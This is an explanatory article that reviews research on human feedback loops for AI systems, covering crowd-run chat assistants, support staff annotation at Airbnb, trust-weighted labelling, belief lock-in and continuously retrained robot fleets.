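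A fair test also needs to compare the swarm with an ordinary vote by the same fans. If 60% of the fans picked correctly in seven of every ten games, and only 27% did in the other three, the average fan would be right about half the time. A majority vote would still get seven of every ten games right without a swarm. Rosenberg's group later studied swarms that diagnosed chest X-rays and forecast financial markets.

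This process doesn't require a model to learn anything. The fans pull the marker until it settles on an answer, and then the process ends. The "artificial intelligence" in the name refers to the group itself. To train a model this way, a developer would have to record the group's answers and use them as labels. Each label would take the time of 75 people, who could have produced 75 labels by working separately.

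### Judges who learn from the model

A group can correct a model only if the group's judgements contain information that did not come from the model. In a swarm, participants watch each other by design, which makes their judgements somewhat less independent. In Prometheus's scheme, people vote on a policy after ten years, and they may have spent those years taking advice from the AI.

Deep Funding's jurors already see AI output before they decide. Beside each pair of projects, Niemerg's app shows which one an AI model would choose and by what factor. The AI's prompt includes a comparison based on a ranking by Gasquez and an instruction to disagree with it less than 10% of the time. When developers judge the software their own project relies on, the app fills in all the shares in advance, and the developers typically correct four to seven of about 70 entries.

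Niemerg intended the suggestions as a reference point, and some corrections added new information. For example, one developer raised a component's share because of upcoming work that the AI had no information about. But contestants can exploit the pre-filled suggestions. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, used them as the strongest clue to the jury's verdicts, reasoning that most jurors would probably change only a few. A model can therefore score well by copying the app's AI, even if it uses little information about the software.

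*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a loop could affect a whole population. A model learns people's beliefs and repeats them, people become more confident because the model seems to agree, and the next version learns from these more confident people. The researchers suspect that this could leave a population with false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

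The analysis starts with a mathematical model in which *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI combines the people's estimates but discounts each person's stated confidence by a factor *λ*₁, and the people discount the AI's confidence by *λ*₂. The people don't realise that the AI's estimate already includes their own, so they count the same evidence twice.

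Confidence here means precision, which is one divided by the variance. Precisions add when somebody combines independent estimates. If each person has confidence *q*, the AI receives (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*q* in total, and each person then gets *λ*₂ times that back. A round trip therefore multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this number is below 1, the recycled part fades and the estimates converge on the truth.

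If each round trip multiplies recycled confidence by more than 1, that confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to their number. The earliest errors then outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people and one AI, this happens when both discount factors are just above 0.1. If both are 0.11, each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by 1.21, and 50 round trips multiply it by nearly 14,000.

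This result proves only that the group will almost certainly not settle on the exact truth. The error could still be small, because the early errors of 100 independent people largely cancel out. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gains from other sources could counteract the loop, and that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

In a simulation, the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 agents with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that summarised the agents' opinions and sent the summary back to them. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The opinions and summaries existed only in the model's context, so no weights changed.

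The agents were copies of one model, were told how far to trust the authority, and received no outside evidence, so real groups may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which groups of only AI models lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AIs balanced creativity and diversity better.

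Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly ideas about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches to a newer model that they could test. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. They also followed the most active 1% of users, to rule out changes in who was using the site as the explanation. All six measures pointed downwards after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

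Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, say they don't know why the drops occurred, and ask for randomised experiments. A new version also differs from the old one in more than the human data it learned from, so a drop after a switch does not show that beliefs passed from people to the model and back.

The data are also open to doubt. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 Bing Copilot users and found that WildChat contains unusually many heavy users and automated requests. Individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months. The habits of the user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mostly because newcomers behaved differently. The study covered tasks and writing style, so it doesn't refute a change in beliefs, but it shows how a change in who uses a system can be mistaken for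 users changing their minds.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a language model's traits when each version is trained on its predecessor's output. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism. When they made each new version by training the original model to imitate the previous version's output, the trait usually persisted or faded. But when they kept training the same model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's, the trait could become extreme. With this method too, starting again from the original model each time mostly prevented that.

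A deployed model that keeps learning from its users' choices is closer to the case in which the trait grew. However, the experiment involved no users and was based on the assumption that they would always prefer the newer answers. Real users might object long before the trait became extreme.

Developers could also try to discount judgements that came from an AI. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to do this and, in simulations, reduced drift and errors by 65% to 91% on average. But a juror's verdict doesn't show how much of it came from the AI's suggestion. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues similarly that removing AI-written text from training data doesn't restore the independence of the people who write the rest. Deep Funding's organisers could measure the AI's influence by hiding its suggestions from a random half of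 the jurors, although with 20 jurors they would detect only a large effect.

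## Crowd workers and support staff who answer users and train the system

People who answer users must help the user as well as train the system, and they have minutes or hours to do it, whereas Deep Funding's jurors could take weeks over a verdict. *Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) describes an early system of this kind, a chat assistant run jointly by paid crowd workers and bots. It grew out of Chorus, in which crowd workers wrote every reply. According to *On Automating Conversations* (Huang, 2019), more than 420 people held over 2,200 conversations with Chorus and its successor between 2016 and 2018.

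### One message through Evorus

Users wrote to Evorus through the messaging app Google Hangouts, and the software recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. A conversation started with one worker and could have up to five. Workers could write replies, or vote for or against replies that other workers and chatbots had proposed. A label showed whether a person or a bot had written each reply.

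In one conversation, a user asked about the weather in Afghanistan. The workers asked which city, and the user answered "Kabul". At this stage of the deployment, Evorus called the chatbot it rated most suitable and another chosen at random every ten seconds. The Weather Bot proposed a forecast of clouds and a few showers. A bot's reply needed votes from two workers. Once the forecast had two votes, Evorus sent it to the user and removed any other proposed replies from the workers' screens, because those replies no longer fitted the conversation.

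Workers' own replies follow a slightly different rule. A vote in favour counts as 1 and a vote against as −0.5, and writers automatically vote for their own replies. Evorus sends a reply when its vote total reaches 0.4 times the number of workers who were active when it was proposed. With five active workers the threshold is 2, so the writer needs one supporter, or two if another worker votes against the reply first.

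This is a much looser test than a majority vote, since two workers out of five can send a reply that the others haven't read. When only one or two workers are active, the threshold is below one vote, so the writer's own vote is enough. About 22% of the workers' messages were written when so few were active.

### What the votes trained

Evorus used the workers' decisions to learn which chatbot to call. It estimated each bot's general chance of success as (*a* + 24.9) / (*m* + 83), where *a* was the number of the bot's replies that workers had accepted and *m* was the number of user messages since the bot joined. A new bot therefore started at 30%. If workers accepted 10 of its replies over the first 100 messages, the estimate fell to 19%.

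Evorus multiplies this estimate by a measure of how closely the new message resembles those the bot has answered successfully. The Weather Bot's developer supplied three example questions to get it started. Every message for which Evorus ranked the Weather Bot first was about the weather, but Evorus ranked it first for only 47% of weather messages. The formula also puts specialized bots at a disadvantage because it counts every user message. A bot that answers all weather questions perfectly will get a low estimate if few people ask about the weather.

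Another bot looked for past messages similar to the new one and proposed what workers had replied then. It started with 3,814 user messages from Chorus. As the collection grew, the bot could improve without any change to a model's weights.

The third component, the vote bot, was a classifier, which is a model that sorts items into categories. Huang and colleagues trained it on 1,682 messages that Chorus workers had approved and 674 that they had voted against. It recognised 98% of the approved messages but only 13% of the rejected ones, so the team let it vote for replies but not against them. The three inputs it found most useful were all about the track record of the worker who wrote the reply. It voted only on workers' replies, so it could not approve replies from other bots.

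The researchers used the workers' pay to decide how confident the vote bot had to be before it voted. A correct vote saved 600 bonus points that a worker would have earned. A wrong vote cost about 889 points on average, because it could send out a bad reply for which Evorus then had to pay the workers. The best threshold was 65% confidence, and they chose 70% to be slightly more careful. The calculation leaves out the harm a bad answer does to the user, which would justify a higher threshold.

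The model that chose between chatbots was updated during deployment, but it consisted of counts and averages. The vote bot's weights were trained on the earlier Chorus votes, and Huang and colleagues describe no retraining after launch.

### What Evorus achieved

Eighty volunteers held 281 conversations with Evorus over more than five months in 2017. In the first phase, with 113 conversations, chatbots supplied 12.44% of the replies, or about two per conversation. Each accepted reply took about 14% fewer human votes on average than in a later period when the automation was off (1.06 versus 1.23), and the cost per reply was about a third lower (14.2 versus 21.1 cents). The two periods had different conversations and mostly different users, so automation may not explain the whole saving.

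Huang and colleagues conclude that the automation didn't reduce quality, but the evidence is limited. Crowd workers rated 54 conversations with automated replies and 46 without, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those with automated replies scored 0.1 higher for satisfaction and for comfort, but 0.3 lower for clarity and nearly 0.4 lower for responsiveness. In the final phase, the software randomly assigned half of the conversations to automation. Only 13 users rated their conversations, four of them from the automated group. The average rating was 4.5 for automated conversations and 4.0 for the others.

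The most successful chatbot in the first phase was the Filler Bot, the simplest of them, which picked one of 13 stock phrases at random. Workers accepted 42% of its proposals, compared with 31% to 33% of those from the other chatbots and 72% of those from other workers. A request for more details is acceptable in most conversations, though it rarely gives users what they need. When the researchers required two votes instead of one to accept a proposal, the bot that reused old answers overtook the Filler Bot. A system that learns only from approval can therefore learn to give bland answers, and a stricter voting rule may help prevent this.

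### Support staff who label their own cases

In customer support, the people who judge a system's replies also have to send them to customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb, where the "agents" are human employees. When a customer writes, a retrieval model searches about 10,000 documents for relevant policies and advice, and a ranking model selects the best. A language model uses these to write a reply. The employee sees two versions, possibly from different models, and decides what to send.

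For each case, the employee makes four kinds of annotation:

- which reply is better, and by how much
- whether they would use it, and why
- whether the documents behind it are relevant
- what information is missing, such as a policy the system didn't find or a practice nobody has written down

A human reviewer and a language model then compare these annotations with what the employee did. They might find that someone preferred reply A but sent reply B, or marked a cancellation policy as irrelevant and then quoted it to the customer. This check works even when only one person has handled the case, because it compares that person's annotations with their own behaviour.

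The accepted annotations change the weights of all three models. Before the pilot, employees labelled old cases in spreadsheets and a separate annotation tool, and each update took three months. Zhao and colleagues say the new process takes weeks, and a comparison in their paper lists weekly updates. Each retraining mixes new annotations with old ones, and the developers test the models before putting them into service.

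The pilot involved 40 employees and more than 5,000 cases from customers in the United States. The table compares the original system with versions retrained on the old kind of labels and on the live ones. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Original | Old labels | Live labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
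| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents that staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Human judges preferred the retrained model's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%. Employees also used its suggestions 4.5% more often. But retraining on the old kind of labels would have produced 40% to 70% of each improvement in the table. The test cases also came from the live annotations, which probably favours models trained on such data.

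The live annotations were better than the old labels for document search and citation only after a language model had filtered out the doubtful ones. The filter removed 14% of the annotations meant for the retrieval and ranking models and 35% of those meant for the reply-writing model. When the researchers switched it off, both document-search scores and the citation score fell to exactly the level of the old labels.

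Employees may also like replies that they would not be willing to send. When Zhao and colleagues trained the reply-writing model on strong preferences alone, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferences for replies that employees had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Employees may check sources more closely when they are responsible for the answer.

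The pilot used a messaging service where customers could wait hours for a reply, which isn't possible in live chat. So the researchers also tested having employees annotate afterwards, using about 2,000 cases. The delay made little difference to most annotations, but agreement with the reviewers about missing information dropped from 76.5% to 63.9%. The researchers recommend recording missing information immediately and leaving the rest until the customer has an answer.

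Annotation also takes time. In that test, the median times for the four steps add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for someone who annotates 11 cases, as employees did in the pilot. The averages add up to nearly three hours a day because a few annotations were very slow. Zhao and colleagues report that the employees were as productive as their coworkers, but warn about fatigue over longer periods. At 11 cases a day, 40 people would finish 5,000 cases in under three working weeks, so the pilot provides little evidence of how carefully they would annotate after a year.

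### When only one person checks each item

At Airbnb, the reviewers could compare an employee's annotation with the reply that employee sent. Many office tasks have no such second record, and each item goes to just one person, so majority voting is impossible and a developer has to decide whose corrections to trust. In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2019) studied this problem at the bank JPMorgan, using the example of a classifier that sorts a team's incoming emails.

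The method gives each person a trust score, which is the share of that person's labels that match the classifier's. In each round, the classifier labels a batch of documents, and each document goes to a randomly chosen person to label. The software then updates the trust scores and retrains the classifier using only labels from people whose scores are high enough. Each person's labels either all count equally or are all ignored for that round. One version excludes people with scores of 0.3 or less, and the other excludes people with scores at or below the team's average.

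The researchers tested the method on newsgroup emails and Reuters news articles, with five simulated labellers. Some always gave the right label, some answered at random, and some made the same mistakes every time. One random labeller barely affected the classifier. With four random labellers and one reliable one, ignoring labellers with low scores clearly helped with the Reuters articles but made very little difference with the emails.

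One person who consistently mistook one category for another did much more damage than one who answered at random. Suppose five people sort emails into four categories, and four of them are always right. If the fifth answers at random, about 85% of the labels for medical emails will be right, and each wrong category will receive 5%. If the fifth instead labels every medical email "computer graphics", that category will receive 20% of the labels, and the classifier will start to learn the mistake. Ignoring people with below-average scores fully repaired the damage with the Reuters articles, but only partly with the emails.

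The method can also penalize reliable people. If the classifier makes mistakes early on, people who correct them get low trust scores. The classifier then stops learning from their corrections, so it keeps making the mistakes and their scores stay low. In a few runs, this made the method worse than trusting everybody. Trusting everyone for the first three rounds helped in the experiments with random labellers, but it can't solve the underlying problem, which is that people can teach a classifier something new only by disagreeing with it.

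The version based on the average would also ignore some people even if all five were excellent, because their scores would differ slightly by chance and some would fall below the average. A team could avoid both problems by sending a small random sample of documents to two people and comparing their answers. Lockhart and colleagues also suggest a way to use the scores without ignoring anyone. A low score might mean that a new employee has misunderstood a category, and somebody could then explain it.

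### How giving feedback changes people's opinions

People who correct a system also form an opinion of it, which may affect their later feedback. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 crowd workers 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. In fact, the researchers had drawn the boxes, with mistakes in 18 photographs. Some participants corrected the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections. The others only said whether each result was right, and believed their answers would go to the researchers afterwards.

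Participants who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. The researchers suspect that people remember errors better when they have had to fix them. But the two groups also differed in what they believed about the system, so the experiment could not show whether the corrections or the expectation of improvement caused the effect.

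The same researchers separated these explanations in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). The first of its three experiments had 107 participants and kept the system's accuracy at 80%. Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect. People who corrected the boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse, but they didn't trust it significantly less, and the difference in their accuracy estimates narrowly missed significance. The abstract's claim that corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy is stronger than these tests support. Two of the four groups were made up of participants from the 2020 study, so this was not an independent replication.

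In the other two experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students, a classifier decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks. It also listed the five words that had influenced it most, and some participants could change the list. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All groups thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

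Honeycutt and colleagues think that people who choose relevant words feel they are teaching the system their own way of thinking, while people who fix a box feel they are cleaning up its mistakes. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways, including the explanations that came with the text. None of the systems learned from the participants, who had to respond to every item, while many real users can choose whether to give feedback.

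When a company retrains a model on its employees' judgements, employees who spend the day fixing obvious mistakes may start to reject good suggestions, and the next model will learn from those rejections. Employees who expect the model to improve may approve suggestions that are no better than before. Employees' impressions of the model therefore can't replace a test on cases with known answers.

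### Pay and the incentive to agree

Evorus paid workers a bonus based on points. A vote for a reply earned 100 points, plus 500 if Evorus sent the reply, and the writer of an accepted reply earned 1,000. But when a new reply needed a second vote, Evorus would normally send it as soon as one other worker voted for it. That worker earned all 600 points whether the reply was good or bad. The scheme gave workers a reason to approve the first acceptable reply they saw, though Huang and colleagues do not measure how often workers voted carelessly.

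Huang and colleagues say that Chorus's incentives encouraged upvotes more than downvotes, and suggest that the resulting shortage of negative examples could explain why the vote bot was so bad at recognising poor replies. A model can thus learn workers' habits, including those that the payment scheme produced.

Paying a fixed amount per task rewards speed in a different way. In the textbook experiments, crowd workers on a flat fee took 19 minutes on average, while students, who received course credit, took 24. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to pay, because a crowd worker who finishes sooner can start another paid task. They did not test this, and the students may have worked differently for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues suggest incentive programmes to maintain annotation quality at Airbnb, but do not report having tried any.

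Low pay makes speed matter more to workers. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that underpaid workers in insecure jobs do most of the labour that AI requires, and that technology companies in richer countries typically outsource it to poorer ones. Many of these workers find jobs through online platforms that treat them as independent providers. They have little reason to spend five unpaid minutes on a difficult example, even if it would be the most useful one for training.

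People may also be training a system to do their own jobs. In Evorus, each good automatic vote saved 600 points that a worker would otherwise have earned, and workers earned no extra bonus when their votes were later used as training data. The effect on Airbnb's employees is less clear. Zhao and colleagues want to automate more of the annotation while keeping people in charge of safety and policy, but they do not report any change in staff numbers.

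An employee who fears replacement might leave out of the annotations what only experienced staff know, which is also what Airbnb most needs them to record immediately. Reviewers can catch some omissions by checking whether the employee told the customer something missing from the annotations, but they have no way to detect knowledge that the employee never mentions.

One possible answer is to give people a share of what the system earns from their contributions. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) analyses this idea with a mathematical model of a platform that sells creators' work and trains a competing AI on it. In the model, paying creators for training data can leave them better off, even as the AI takes over their sales. But the payment also changes the price the platform sets for their work, which can make the AI replace more of it. Support staff earn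 wages rather than sales revenue, so the result may not apply to them.

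## Remote operators of robot fleets

A remote robot operator has to correct a movement that has already begun, often through a camera and over the internet, whereas a support employee can reread a reply before the customer sees it. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) names Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose robots hand control to remote operators when the robots are stuck or at risk. Each takeover gets the robot out of trouble and gives the company a demonstration to train on.

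### Why small mistakes grow

Suppose a company trains a robot to fold shirts by recording a skilled person. The person rarely misses the cloth, so the recordings contain almost no examples of what to do after a miss. The robot misses more often, and a miss leaves the shirt crumpled in a position that no recording covers. The robot is then more likely to make another mistake, which leaves the shirt in an even less familiar position. Researchers call this compounding error.

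If a robot has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each action and never recovers once it has, it will take an average of about 5 wrong actions over 100 actions and about 19 over 200. Doubling the length of the task therefore nearly quadruples the number of errors. If the robot could recover immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The robot first learns from demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and an expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. A training program adds these answers to all the earlier examples and retrains the policy, and the robot tries again. Because the robot's own actions lead to these situations, the new examples include its typical mistakes and how to recover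 from them.

People find it awkward to give those answers because they have to choose actions while the robot does something else. A later variant, HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), lets the person watch and take over when the robot is about to fail. The policy then learns to imitate what the person did. The feedback changes the weights in both versions, but HG-DAgger requires somebody to watch the robot all the time.

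### Sharing a few people among many robots

Watching every robot constantly is too expensive for a large fleet, so companies want each operator to cover several robots. This works better when a large group of operators shares a pool of robots. Suppose each robot needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. If one person looks after ten robots, two or more of them will need help at once about 9% of the time. If ten people share 100 robots, more than ten robots will need help at once only about 1% of the time. But a person or program then has to decide who helps which robot.

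Hoque and colleagues studied this decision for robots that all use one policy and keep learning from the people who help them. Their program ranks the robots by a priority score at each time step. Anyone resetting a robot finishes the job. Anyone steering a robot stays for a minimum time, to avoid switching back and forth, and then stays only if the robot still has a high priority. Whoever is free goes to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if people are idle.

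Any formula can supply the scores. Hoque and colleagues propose one that gives top priority to robots that have already failed, because they do nothing until somebody resets them. Robots whose policy is uncertain come next, followed by robots that a separate model predicts will fail soon. For an initial period, however, the program skips robots that have failed, because a badly trained robot would soon fail again after a reset, whereas steering a working robot produces examples that improve the policy for all the robots.

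To compare such schemes, the researchers defined the return on human effort, or ROHE:

ROHE = (*M*/*N*) × *R* / (1 + *H*)

Here *M* is the number of people, *N* the number of robots, *R* the fleet's total reward and *H* the total time people spend helping. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. In the experiments, *R* was the number of completed tasks and *H* was human time in hundreds of time steps. If ten people help 100 robots for 40,000 time steps in total and the fleet completes 5,000 tasks, the ROHE is 0.1 × 5,000/(1 + 400), or about 1.25.

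A fleet's ROHE rises when it needs less help, so a fleet that gets little done can still score higher than a more productive one. If the same fleet completed only 500 tasks with 1,000 time steps of help, its ROHE would be about 4.5. A company paid by the parcel would prefer the fleet with the lower score. The ratio therefore has to be reported with the number of completed tasks, as it is in the researchers' results.

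They first tested the method on 100 simulated robots with ten supervisors, which were trained software agents that always acted in the same way. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The policy started with 5,000 examples and kept learning over 10,000 time steps. The proposed scoring formula produced more completed tasks and a higher ROHE than every alternative on all three tasks. The abstract reports a ROHE up to 8.8 times as high, which is the most favourable comparison.

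Resetting failed robots promptly also had a drawback in the cube task. The task was so hard that the robots soon dropped the cube again, and the fleet needed more resets than under other schemes.

In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed a small cube to a target. They steered the arms over the internet by choosing one of four pushes on a keyboard, and moved the cube by hand when it was out of reach. Each run lasted 250 time steps. The proposed method again did best, but only by a little.

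Hoque and colleagues suspect that human behavior was part of the reason. When two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, so the policy learns to give each a probability of about 50%. The program treats this as uncertainty and requests help that the robot doesn't need. Cohen's cautious imitator avoids this problem because it requests help only when its models' predictions differ.

### Robots that predict their own failures

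A program can allocate people only if it detects trouble early enough. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that tries to predict trouble. It uses a world model, trained on robot videos to predict what the cameras will show next. At each moment, the world model generates 20 possible continuations of the robot's current movement, and two detectors examine them.

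One detector is a classifier trained to recognize situations like those in which people took over before, using the moments just before each takeover as examples of failure. The other measures how far the predicted situation is from anything in the collected data, so it can detect new situations. If either detector raises an alarm, the system alerts a person, who watches and decides whether to take over.

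The full cycle works as follows:

1. The policy starts with human demonstrations, and people watch every attempt in the first round because there are no detectors yet.
2. Software records each attempt and marks which actions came from a person.
3. The developers merge the new recordings with all the earlier ones and retrain the policy. They also update both detectors.
4. The robots start the next round with the new policy, and people watch only when a detector raises an alarm.

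The detector for unfamiliar situations becomes more tolerant as the robots improve. Liu and colleagues set its alarm level as a percentile of the distances it normally sees. According to their graph, the level rises from about the 78th percentile for a task that people do entirely to about the 94th for one that the robot does entirely. (Their printed formula contains the human share instead of the robot's share, which would make the detector stricter as the robots improve, so it is probably a slip.)

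The researchers ran three rounds with 12 simulated kitchen tasks and 10 tasks on a real arm. They report that the policy's success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% in the real world. Robots and people together succeeded more than 95% of the time in both settings. The real-world evaluation used 20 attempts per task, and five people did all the supervising.

The detectors didn't always agree with a person who watched everything. On five simulated tasks, the share of human interventions that matched the detectors' predictions ranged from 45% for turning off a tap to 99% for placing a coffee mug. After the first round, people watch only when there is an alarm, so if a detector misses a failure, the robot gets no help and no takeover is added to the data that trains the next detector. People could discover such failures by watching a small random sample of the attempts that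 raise no alarm, as in Christiano's proposal.

### New weights within seconds

In Sirius-Fleet, robots don't benefit from a correction until the next round. *SOP* (Scalable Online Post-training), published in January 2026 by the robot maker AgiBot, describes a system that retrains the robots' policy continuously while they work. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. AgiBot started with an existing model of this kind and trained it on about 160 hours of recordings of its own tasks.

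Each robot runs the latest policy, and a person can take over when it fails or seems unsure. A computer on the robot's side stores the whole attempt, including any takeover, and uploads it when the attempt ends. A training program in the cloud adds it to a shared collection and keeps updating the weights without waiting for other robots to finish. It publishes a new checkpoint every 25 training steps.

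The robots can download a checkpoint in seconds to tens of seconds. They switch to it only between attempts, so a robot never changes policy halfway through folding a shirt. To keep the download small (about 780 megabytes), the program trains only the parts of the model that process images and produce movements, and leaves the language part unchanged.

The training program gives each task an equal share of every batch so that a busy task doesn't dominate the training of the shared model. Within each task, it mixes new recordings with old demonstrations according to the model's recent error on each. If ℓ₁ is the recent average error on new recordings and ℓ₂ is the error on old demonstrations, the share of new recordings is e^(αℓ₁) / (e^(αℓ₁) + e^(ℓ₂)). The constant α is greater than 1, which favours new data. If α were 2 and both errors were 0.5, new recordings would make up about 62% of the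 task's examples. The program keeps this share between 20% and 80%, so the model always continues to train on some old demonstrations.

AgiBot tested the system on ten two-armed robots. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes, and all ten trained one shared model for three hours. With HG-DAgger, which trains the model on human corrections, it succeeded in 94% of grocery attempts, 96% of laundry attempts and 98% of box attempts. It also completed roughly twice as many attempts per hour as models trained without the continuous loop. The system also works with reinforcement learning, but HG-DAgger gave better results, especially with groceries, where the robot has to recognise many different products.

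These are good results, although the 98% comes from 49 boxes out of 50, so the true rate could be as low as 90%. The hourly figures exclude the time people spent resetting the scene. Roughly 70% of the groceries in the test had also appeared in the three hours of training, so the test measures how well the robots learned that shop more than how well they would do in a new one. *SOP* reports that laundry folding and box assembly later ran for more than 36 hours without getting worse.

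The clearest evidence for training in the robot's own situations comes from a comparison with more demonstrations. AgiBot started with a model trained on half the usual data. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of continuous training raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are elapsed time, which would amount to 12 hours of robot time if all four robots in AgiBot's smaller experiments took part.

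A separate experiment on groceries varied the number of robots:

| Robots | Success rate after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% success | Total robot minutes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one, so together they needed about 65% more robot time, although *SOP* calls the speed-up nearly linear. The larger group did reach a higher success rate. AgiBot suggests that one robot learns the peculiarities of its own workstation, while several provide more varied experience. It leaves open whether the pattern continues in much larger fleets.

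The speed of the loop also leaves little time for checking. Cursor tests each new version of its coding model before release, but *SOP* describes no such test between the training program and the robots. A bad update could therefore reach all ten robots within a minute. The operators are already watching for failures, so they would probably notice the problem, but only from the robots' behaviour.

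### Learning from the fleet's own successes

Continuous training still needs somebody to take over when a robot fails. Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues tried to remove that need in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), a study with up to 96 AgiBot robots. They first trained the policy in the usual way, with demonstrations followed by HG-DAgger on several robots. After that, operators no longer steered the robots and only recorded whether each attempt succeeded, reset the scene and watched for safety problems.

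The robots then learned by imitating their own successes. Imitating them all equally would mostly have repeated what the robots could already do, so Yu and colleagues used the failures to decide which successes to practise more. When an attempt failed, their software took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end and found the ten closest matches among all the robots' stored successes. The training program then used those passages more often, along with about a second of movement on either side.

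Suppose a robot fails to fit a charger into a phone box. The software may find that another robot held the charger at a similar angle, turned it slightly and succeeded. It then gives the shared policy extra training on that movement, and every robot receives the updated policy. It never uses the failed movement as an example to imitate. The emphasis on each successful movement fades as new failures come in, so training stays focused on the policy's current weaknesses.

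Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had contributed no training data. The table shows the success rate before and after this stage, with the largest fleet they used for each task.

| Task | Robots | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
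| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The improvement depended on the matching step. In a smaller experiment on phone packing with 16 robots, the full method raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the matching and imitated all successes equally, the rate fell to 64.2%. So training a policy only on its fleet's successes can make it worse. Even with the full method, fleets of eight robots ended up below their starting rates on both stool assembly and phone packing, possibly because they had too few successes to match with their failures.

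In the same experiment, sending new weights to the robots every 500 training steps worked best. Sending them every 100 steps reduced the success rate to 75.0%, and waiting 1,500 steps reduced it to 80.0%. AgiBot's system publishes weights every 25 steps, but it trains on human corrections with a different setup, so the best interval probably depends on the method.

Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot worked for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment can't show whether 96 robots learn more from a given number of attempts than 16 robots working six times as long.

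The longest test on phone packing ran for a working day with an hour's lunch break. The 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute. Faults interrupted 22 robots, but the others kept working, and the fleet lost 1.3% of its time. In a replay of the day's records, making every update wait for the slowest robot cut the number of attempts by two thirds.

Yu and colleagues argue that the method can scale without a matching increase in expert steering, and the results support this. But the remaining human work grows with the fleet. At 24 attempts a minute, people had to give 24 verdicts a minute and reset the scene as often. Judging whether a phone is in its box takes less skill than steering two robot arms, but a wrong verdict does more damage here than in AgiBot's system. If an operator marks a badly packed box as a success, the whole attempt becomes an example for the fleet to imitate.

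### Operators' mistakes, habits and attention

Steering robots remotely is hard. In the same study, six people each tried every task 20 times by controlling the robots themselves. They succeeded in about 75% of attempts at packing the phone and 72% at plugging in the charger, far below the success rates of the final policies. Operators can still help a stuck robot by taking over, but their actions are not necessarily correct.

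During the initial training with human takeovers, Yu and colleagues therefore filtered the recordings in several ways:

- They kept takeovers only from attempts that ended in success.
- They dropped the beginning of each takeover, because people often hesitate or move abruptly when they take control.
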